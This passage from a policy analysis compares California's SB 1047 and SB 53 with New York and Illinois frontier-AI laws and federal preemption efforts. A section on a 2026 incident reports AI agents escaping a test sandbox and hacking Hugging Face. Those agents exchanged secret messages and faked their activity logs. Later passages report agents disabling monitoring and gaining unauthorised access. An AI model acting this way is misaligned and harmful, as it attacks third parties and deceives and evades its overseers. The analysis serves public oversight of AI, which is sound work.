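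OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work.

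The dispute was therefore partly about what the framework meant. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, who had moved from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI was right, it could have avoided the problem by rewriting the passage before the release, which SB 53 makes easy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company chooses its own plan and may change it, but must not break it or lie about it.

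The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is publicly known, the state has never said which side was right. If a court excused a company because of its own unclear drafting, SB 53 would give developers another reason to write vaguely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The law's biggest test came that summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and was running them in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the open internet.

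The models worked as agents, meaning they pursued a goal without a person directing each step. Many of them got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

Mission Local reports figures from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

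Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

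### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights must also cause such harm to count, and there was no sign that anyone had taken OpenAI's weights. The damage from the break-in was also far below what the law treats as a catastrophe.

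The remaining kind, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, is a harder case. The law makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so unless it was also testing whether the agents would deceive OpenAI itself, the exception arguably does not apply to the secret messages and faked logs. KQED went too far when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running.

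OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. There was a reasonable argument that it did, because hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. The opposite argument is that breaking into one software company, without injuring anyone, is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Cal OES's answer was defensible, but the text did not clearly require it.

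Snow also spoke before late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings. OpenAI employees had described the message boards at a conference earlier that month, but the fuller account of the deception came after the hearing. There is no public sign that Cal OES reconsidered its answer.

Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, and these might also have helped. OpenAI's may have mentioned the unreleased model, but the summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check whether they contained any warning.

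### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it included several ways to trigger a report. The vetoed bill's text mostly supports his claim, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being right.

SB 1047 did not require anyone to be hurt and had no exception for evaluations. An event had to happen in one of four listed ways, and the break-in fits two, because the agents acted on their own rather than at a user's request and the sandbox, a technical control, failed critically. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's size and cost thresholds. OpenAI's most capable models in 2026 probably do, although the company does not publish the figures.

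SB 1047 required that the event "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and it is unclear whether this one did. For cyberattacks, a critical harm meant a severe attack on critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not infrastructure of the same kind as a power grid. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the break-in revealed a danger without increasing it. The attorney general could have replied that hundreds of hacking agents loose on the internet, with their filters off, did increase the danger for as long as they were there. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, so SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but Wiener's claim is not certain.

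A report on the July attack alone might not have changed much. OpenAI would have had 72 hours after learning of the attack to tell the attorney general, and it disclosed the attack publicly within days anyway. The earlier events matter more. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If it had recognised that activity as a reportable incident, the state could have known about the problem some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

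It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill's security and shutdown requirements would still have applied, but a shutdown helps only if the company notices a problem. Calvin claimed only that the state could have started building a system of mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years.

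Newsom's office disputed that the veto was a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the criticism ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true only in a limited sense, because the legislature has to approve any new definitions.

Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom for a veto in 2024 declined to comment or did not answer. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said federal regulation would be better. He blamed the incident on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate it. A federal regulator might well have more expertise than California's, but Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law two years after the veto.

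Despite his remarks about SB 1047, Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and that he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

### What the investigators agreed not to examine

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate. SB 53 gave outside investigators no right of access, so OpenAI could set conditions.

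The investigators looked at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, even though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin said their report "did a good job" but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures or what the company knew and when.

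These limits do not invalidate the findings about the agents, and a company might have legitimate reasons to keep some security details from outsiders. But the excluded questions were the ones on which OpenAI had the most to lose and which a regulator would most want answered. The audits that SB 1047 would have required might have produced answers to some of them.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

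California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use other powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into hacking risks (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Fifteen states jointly demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he wrote, OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also wrote that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of the escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

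Bonta revealed that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, he said, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. SB 53 was supposed to ensure that the state learned of this kind of event, but the state got the number through an investigation, after an attack had already become public.

Bonta accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) emphasizes this charge of obstruction. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab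 had identified (Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). No court has yet evaluated either account.

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Those remedies could be worth far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices as well as unlawful ones, which fits his argument that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

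SB 53 could still matter to a case like this one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even if nobody was hurt. He also mentions that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents used deception to do this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

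Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but four of them sued AI developers that month under a different law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They describe the Hugging Face attack as one of many events in which models acted without human control. Unlike the attorney general, they are asking for court orders against most of the leading American developers at once.

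### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

Constantin writes that OpenAI once fought SB 53, and other reports agree. The public record is less clear, because the company's 2025 letter to Newsom did not name the bill.

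OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which describes the attack on Hugging Face well. It would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, because no third party would be involved, or a model that faked its logs and stayed inside the company. It might not cover the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential.

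OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", and its handling of its own models gives some support for this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it could install stronger controls. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing.

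Those costs also suggest a less generous explanation for OpenAI's request. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said large companies like OpenAI could absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. A stricter law might therefore protect OpenAI's lead. The request also gave the company something to show regulators and investors a month after an embarrassing failure.

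The two motives are compatible. A company that has decided to pay for expensive safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, and the public may still benefit. The competitive worry would be greatest if the new duties applied to every frontier developer. If they applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's heaviest duties do now, small companies would be exempt and the duties would mainly affect OpenAI's largest rivals. The narrow definition is a better reason for suspicion, because it would leave much of what went wrong inside OpenAI unreported.

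### What the law still lacks

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies three main gaps. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and the government needs to receive enough information about serious incidents. The state also needs a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and each model helps build a more capable successor.

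The first two gaps were clear in the summer, when the state had no evaluators of its own examining OpenAI's models and the incident rules produced no report. On the third, SB 53 does require large developers to disclose how they manage some internal risks, but it sets no limit on how quickly they may use one model to develop the next.

Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If the state acts too early, it may entrench bad rules, and if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly produces evidence should help legislators decide what to do next. This is a reasonable defence of starting with transparency, but SB 53 contributed little that the public can see to the evidence about the summer's incidents. The best evidence came from a hacked company, voluntary disclosures and a subpoena.

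Many practical choices also remain open, including how much detail frameworks must contain and how officials should sort incident reports. The writers know the law well but are not detached from it. The lead writer, Scott Singer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the 2025 report that SB 53 put into law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another writer now works at Cal OES, and two work at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047 in 2024, was one of the advisers and is now at OpenAI.

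### New audit laws and an executive order

The two auditing laws that Newsom signed on 9 September address the shortage of evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system in which the state approves "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. The criteria for approval are due by 1 May 2027. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an assessment would be relevant in a later lawsuit over harm but would not settle whether the developer was liable. Developers therefore have some reason to volunteer.

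AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, will require auditors to register with the state and meet standards for independence and reporting. This should make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly auditor, but the law does not require AI companies to hire auditors.

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to speed up work on both laws and to recommend rules on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

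The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due. The Government Operations Agency, which would have written SB 1047's audit rules, prepared them after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed that:

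- the state, and not the companies, should set minimum safety standards for all AI companies;
- independent bodies should test and verify models during training, development and use;
- companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

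Several of these recommendations go beyond SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but would not have let state officials order a shutdown. Its safety guidance would have been nonbinding and its audits annual. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought its standards were too stringent for harmless uses of large models. He has now endorsed recommendations that could place heavier demands on many more companies, after what his office called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their tests.

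The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any bill based on them. Members cannot introduce bills for the 2027 session until the new legislature first meets on 7 December 2026.

Moses expects some version of a shutdown law to pass, but writes that he does not know who is drafting binding safety requirements. He was new to California AI policy when he wrote this, so his forecast deserves only modest weight. The timing he describes is a firmer obstacle. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A bill with an urgency clause could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SB 53 received two-thirds in both, but SB 1047, which required much more of the companies, did not in the Assembly.

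## Which demands survived in California, New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models since Newsom signed SB 53, and both laws copy much of its text. All three states now require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires outside audits. No state has adopted a release ban, a shutdown requirement or new liability for harm. Legislators in California and New York passed release bans, but their governors kept those bans from becoming law.

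### What New York's legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's bill. Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and much of it closely resembled that bill. As first printed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required annual outside audits and barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported such a risk.

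The maximum penalty was 5 per cent of the developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15 per cent for later violations. SB 1047 had set 10 and 30 per cent, but of the cost of a single model.

The New York bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its rules for computing clusters and its oversight board. It added a rule for small models made by distillation from larger ones, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's focus on size.

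Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower section before passing the New York State Senate's amended *RAISE Act* (2025) in June 2025. They also replaced the percentage penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. They kept the release ban, which applied even to a developer's own use of a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

New York's June text might have dealt with the Hugging Face break-in better than SB 1047 would have. It would have given a developer 72 hours to report a model acting on its own if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so an event that only revealed a danger could have qualified. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the break-in because it revealed a danger without increasing it.

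### What Governor Hochul had changed

New York's governor can renegotiate a bill that has already passed by signing it on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's law or veto the bill.

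City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul at first treated her rewrite of the bill as her best offer, but legislators thought it too weak to accept. They eventually won some improvements. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and legislators' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

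The New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no release ban, no duty to add safeguards and no rule on distilled models. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are nearly identical to SB 53's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than SB 53 in several ways:

- developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California;
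- a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules;
- large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay the cost of running the law;
- the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation.

The office is probably the most valuable of these. It must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, while outsiders in California have to guess which companies qualify. It can also consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Neither the June text nor SB 53 included the office, so it presumably came out of the negotiations with Hochul.

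New York's shorter deadline matters less because the state copied SB 53's definition of an incident, under which a developer might not have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in at all.

### How Illinois won audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, wrote Illinois's bill, SB 315. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she said it aimed to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". MeriTalk reports that the bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

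Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the three state laws share the "same core regulatory template". The Illinois law combines SB 53's definitions and narrow whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statements and higher penalties. Existing state officials will administer it, rather than a specialised office like New York's. Incident reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

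The three states' laws differ mainly on audits. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with its published framework and the law's other transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no similar requirement in California or New York law. Neither of California's auditing laws of September 2026 requires developers to hire an auditor.

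Such an audit could have helped with the unresolved dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An Illinois auditor would have to reach a conclusion, and the developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The Illinois audits are weaker than those in SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand an unredacted report, but the Illinois law guarantees officials only a redacted one. The Illinois law also lets a developer make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict their notes. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work.

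Parts of the audit provision closely follow the first version of the RAISE Act. Both require a lead auditor's signature and an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". New York's legislators had removed that language more than a year earlier, so wording dropped in one state can still reappear in another.

### The fate of each demand

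The table shows how far each demand got. "Vetoed" means that it was in the final SB 1047 when Newsom rejected the bill.

| Demand | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Vetoed | Law | Law | Law, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Vetoed | Law, 15 days | Law, 72 hours | Law, 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Vetoed | Law, narrowed by September 2025 | Dropped before passage | Law, narrow |
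| Annual outside audits | Vetoed | Added in July 2025, dropped by September | Dropped before passage | Law, from 2028 |
| Shutdown | Vetoed | Duty to disclose ability added in July 2025, dropped by September | Not in the bill | Not in the law |
| Release ban | Vetoed | Not in the bill | Passed, then removed in the governor's rewrite | Not in the law |
| Liability for harm | State damages vetoed | Not in the bill | Limits on shifting liability dropped before passage | Not in the law |
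| Regulator | Division dropped in August 2024; weaker board vetoed | None; Cal OES takes reports | New office, added in the governor's rewrite | None; existing agency takes reports |

Two legislatures have passed release bans, and both times the governor vetoed or removed them. For this demand, at least, getting the governor's approval was harder than persuading legislators. Audit requirements were usually dropped earlier. Legislators cut them from SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York before the final vote, though a governor's office may have privately influenced either decision.

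The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but this matters less than it seems from the table. New York's general whistleblower law has a much lower threshold of harm than SB 53's special rule, so it may protect more AI workers. Shutdown requirements have had fewer chances to become law than the other demands, because the New York bill never included one.

### Cost and existing practice

One explanation is that states adopted the demands that cost companies least. Publishing a safety framework is cheap, while a release ban could stop a company from selling its best product. Damages after a disaster could cost even more. This explanation fits the cheapest and most expensive demands fairly well.

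Cost is a weaker explanation for the demands in between. An annual audit is a small expense for a company that spends more than $100 million on training a model, and it would cost about the same under New York's law as under Illinois's, but only Illinois adopted it. The explanation is also circular if the main evidence that a demand is expensive is that companies fought it.

Another possibility is that states mostly required what the leading companies already did. The California Legislature makes this point about published frameworks in the preamble of SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and New York's law repeats it almost word for word. It is hard for a company to argue that a rule it already follows is unworkable.

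These two explanations are hard to separate for published frameworks, because requiring a company to do what it already does adds little cost. Incident reports are a better test. Companies did not routinely send them to state officials before SB 53, but the reports cost little to produce, especially under a definition that excludes most incidents. All three states adopted them, which supports the cost explanation. Audits support the explanation based on existing practice, because they were affordable but not yet normal practice, and they failed in two of the three states.

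Whether a demand survived may depend more on who makes the final judgement than on cost. The duties that passed in all three states let a company decide what its framework promises and, at least at first, whether an event counts as an incident. A release ban or a duty of reasonable care would let a court decide that the company had misjudged the danger. Illinois's auditors do judge companies, but mostly against the companies' own promises. This explanation fits the table better than cost alone, though it would be easy to come up with after seeing the table.

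The governors may also have thought disclosure was the better policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That view doesn't fit the legislators in California and New York, who had voted for more than disclosure.

### Newsom's experts and Anthropic's support

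The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 probably made it easier for him to sign SB 53, whose preamble cites their report twice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law adopted key elements of the report. But the law left out other recommendations, such as a safe harbour for outside researchers.

Legislators in New York passed a stronger bill without a report from their governor. That shows a legislature doesn't need one, but it is little evidence of whether a governor does. Hochul based her rewrite on California's law, so New York also benefited indirectly from Newsom's experts.

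The effect of a major developer's support is also hard to assess. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's cautious letter in its favour, and signed SB 53 after the company formally endorsed it. A full endorsement may carry more weight than a hesitant letter, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after Wiener had weakened it. The amendments could have persuaded both Anthropic and Newsom, in which case the endorsement would have added little.

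A better test would be a bill that a large developer endorsed before the governor's office negotiated over it, but there is no such bill among the California cases.

### Federal inaction and the campaigners' experience

All three governors criticized the federal government. When Hochul signed RAISE, she wrote that it "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Daily Herald). Newsom's office said SB 53 filled a gap the federal government had left.

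But Congress had not acted in 2024 either, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while admitting that California might have to act alone. In 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order and the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, which may have made a state law look more urgent. That urgency cannot explain why states chose to require publication rather than audits or release bans, because federal inaction was an equally good reason for those.

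The last explanation is that campaigners learned from the veto. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned for SB 53, and Wiener wrote a much smaller bill and worked with Newsom's office. Their experience plausibly helped, because they knew which provisions had caused the most trouble and already had relationships with legislators and the companies.

New York offers the best evidence that Wiener's more modest approach was not the only way to get a transparency law. Gounardes also introduced RAISE after the veto of SB 1047, but his bill included a release ban, audits and large penalties. He and Bores ended up with a law very similar to SB 53 but stricter on deadlines, penalties and oversight. Their more ambitious bill did not prevent a deal, and it may have given them more to trade.

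However, New York had an advantage that California did not. Hochul could propose, as a compromise, a law that another Democratic governor had already signed, and legislators could negotiate for stronger terms. That law might not have existed if Wiener had insisted on a release ban in 2025. The New York result shows that ambitious demands can work once another state has set a minimum, but not that they would have worked in California.

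SB 53 most likely passed because it required much less than SB 1047 and because Newsom's office took part in writing it. The experts' report and Anthropic's endorsement probably made his decision easier. The evidence doesn't show whether he would have signed the bill without them.

### Why three states are weak evidence

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions and many of its duties, so the success of publication and incident reporting in all three states is closer to one victory than to three separate ones. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in a 2025 summary that SB 53 mirrored the New York bill. The disclosure rules were similar, but New York's bill still had a release ban and a maximum penalty of $30 million at that point. The bill closely matched SB 53 only after Hochul had it rewritten.

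Illinois's audit requirement is more informative because neither of the other states had enacted one. But Illinois differed in other ways that could each have helped the requirement pass. It had a different governor, and much of the political fight had already taken place in the other two states. Illinois also acted later. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

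The Hugging Face break-in is not a plausible cause. Pritzker signed the law ten days before Hugging Face announced it.

The comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 has the same problem. Between 2024 and 2025, Wiener cut the demands, the governor's office joined the negotiations, the experts reported, Anthropic gave stronger support, developers began to publish warnings about their own models, and a new president took office. With only two bills and at least six changes, nobody can say how much each change mattered.

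The table also includes only bills that reached a governor, so it isn't enough to estimate each demand's chances fairly. Weak transparency bills may have failed in other states, and if many did, publication is harder to win than it looks here.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Dougherty (2026) described the three states' laws as an attempt to build a national standard state by state, and reported lawmakers' estimate that the three have about 40 per cent of the US AI market. Congress could still undo much of this through preemption. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and a federal statute can also explicitly bar states from regulating a subject.

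After an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed in summer 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not stop New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which followed in July 2026.

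Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's later steps. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a draft statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can erase state laws. EPIC has a clear interest in the dispute, but its claim about the president is sound, because he cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

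Executive action can still put pressure on a state, even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Colorado may have had other reasons for changing the law.

The bills in Congress are the more serious threat to state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 called for "one federal rulebook for AI". But Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would also place a duty of care on AI developers, which SB 53 does not. A federal law could remove state rules and still give safety advocates a duty of care they had failed to win from the states.

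The same trade-off appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development, but not AI use, for three years. It would also have created federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification bodies (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

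In July Obernolte and Trahan followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a federal power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state has a comparable power. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports.

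The state campaigns have had most of their success in those areas. Much would depend on the word "new". If it protected existing laws, SB 53 would survive, but California could not easily add the audits and wider incident reporting that its officials recommended in November. It could be harder to settle whether Illinois's audit duty, which does not begin until 2028, would also be protected.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different rule, "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective rules. Illinois could probably keep its audit requirement if the federal law required no audits. Companies and states could still argue about which rules are more protective, particularly when a state law is stricter in one way and looser in another.

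The state laws also provide for federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York may accept reports made under an equivalent federal incident rule. Illinois lets a developer meet the whole state law by following federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

As of late November 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and the administration had relied only on executive action. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill there is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. That makes broad preemption less likely for now. But Trump would still have to sign any federal law, so a compromise could require Democrats to give up some state powers in return for federal ones.

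## What the advocacy spending achieved

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, but it is hard to tell how much of that the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2024 campaign. Professional evaluators of advocacy often face this problem, and they disagree about how far better measurement can solve it.

### How to judge a campaign

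*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt, argues that the methods funders use to evaluate clinics and job training are nearly useless for advocacy. A clinic can count its patients every day, but a campaign may achieve nothing for years and then win suddenly, or do everything well and lose.

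Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that ended in 2010. Supporters of health-care reform and of limits on carbon emissions both ran large, well-funded campaigns for a decade or more, and the climate campaign also won substantial support from large businesses. Congress passed the health-care law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck".

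They recommend judging a funder's whole portfolio of grants over many years, since a few successes can make up for many failures. They would also evaluate organisations instead of single campaigns, by asking whether a group adapts when its plans fail and whether insiders listen to it. They would check whether a new law lasts, because opponents keep working against it after it passes.

Teles later compared advocacy to a revolver with 20,000 chambers that campaigners spin every day. They need to have loaded a bullet, but when the gun fires depends mostly on chance. He said in *A shield not a sword*, Firetail's interview with both writers, that this is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

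This approach relies on the evaluator's judgement, which outsiders can't easily check. Teles and Schmitt themselves warn that leaders who are friends rate each other too generously, a danger in a field as small as AI safety. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes a more structured method, which rates a project on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. The ratings make the judgement easier to inspect, but anyone rating SB 1047 now would already know the outcome, which could bias them.

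### What a large study found about money

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) examines whether money wins policy fights in Washington. Most earlier research had looked at famous cases, which are unusual almost by definition. Baumgartner and his colleagues instead picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on.

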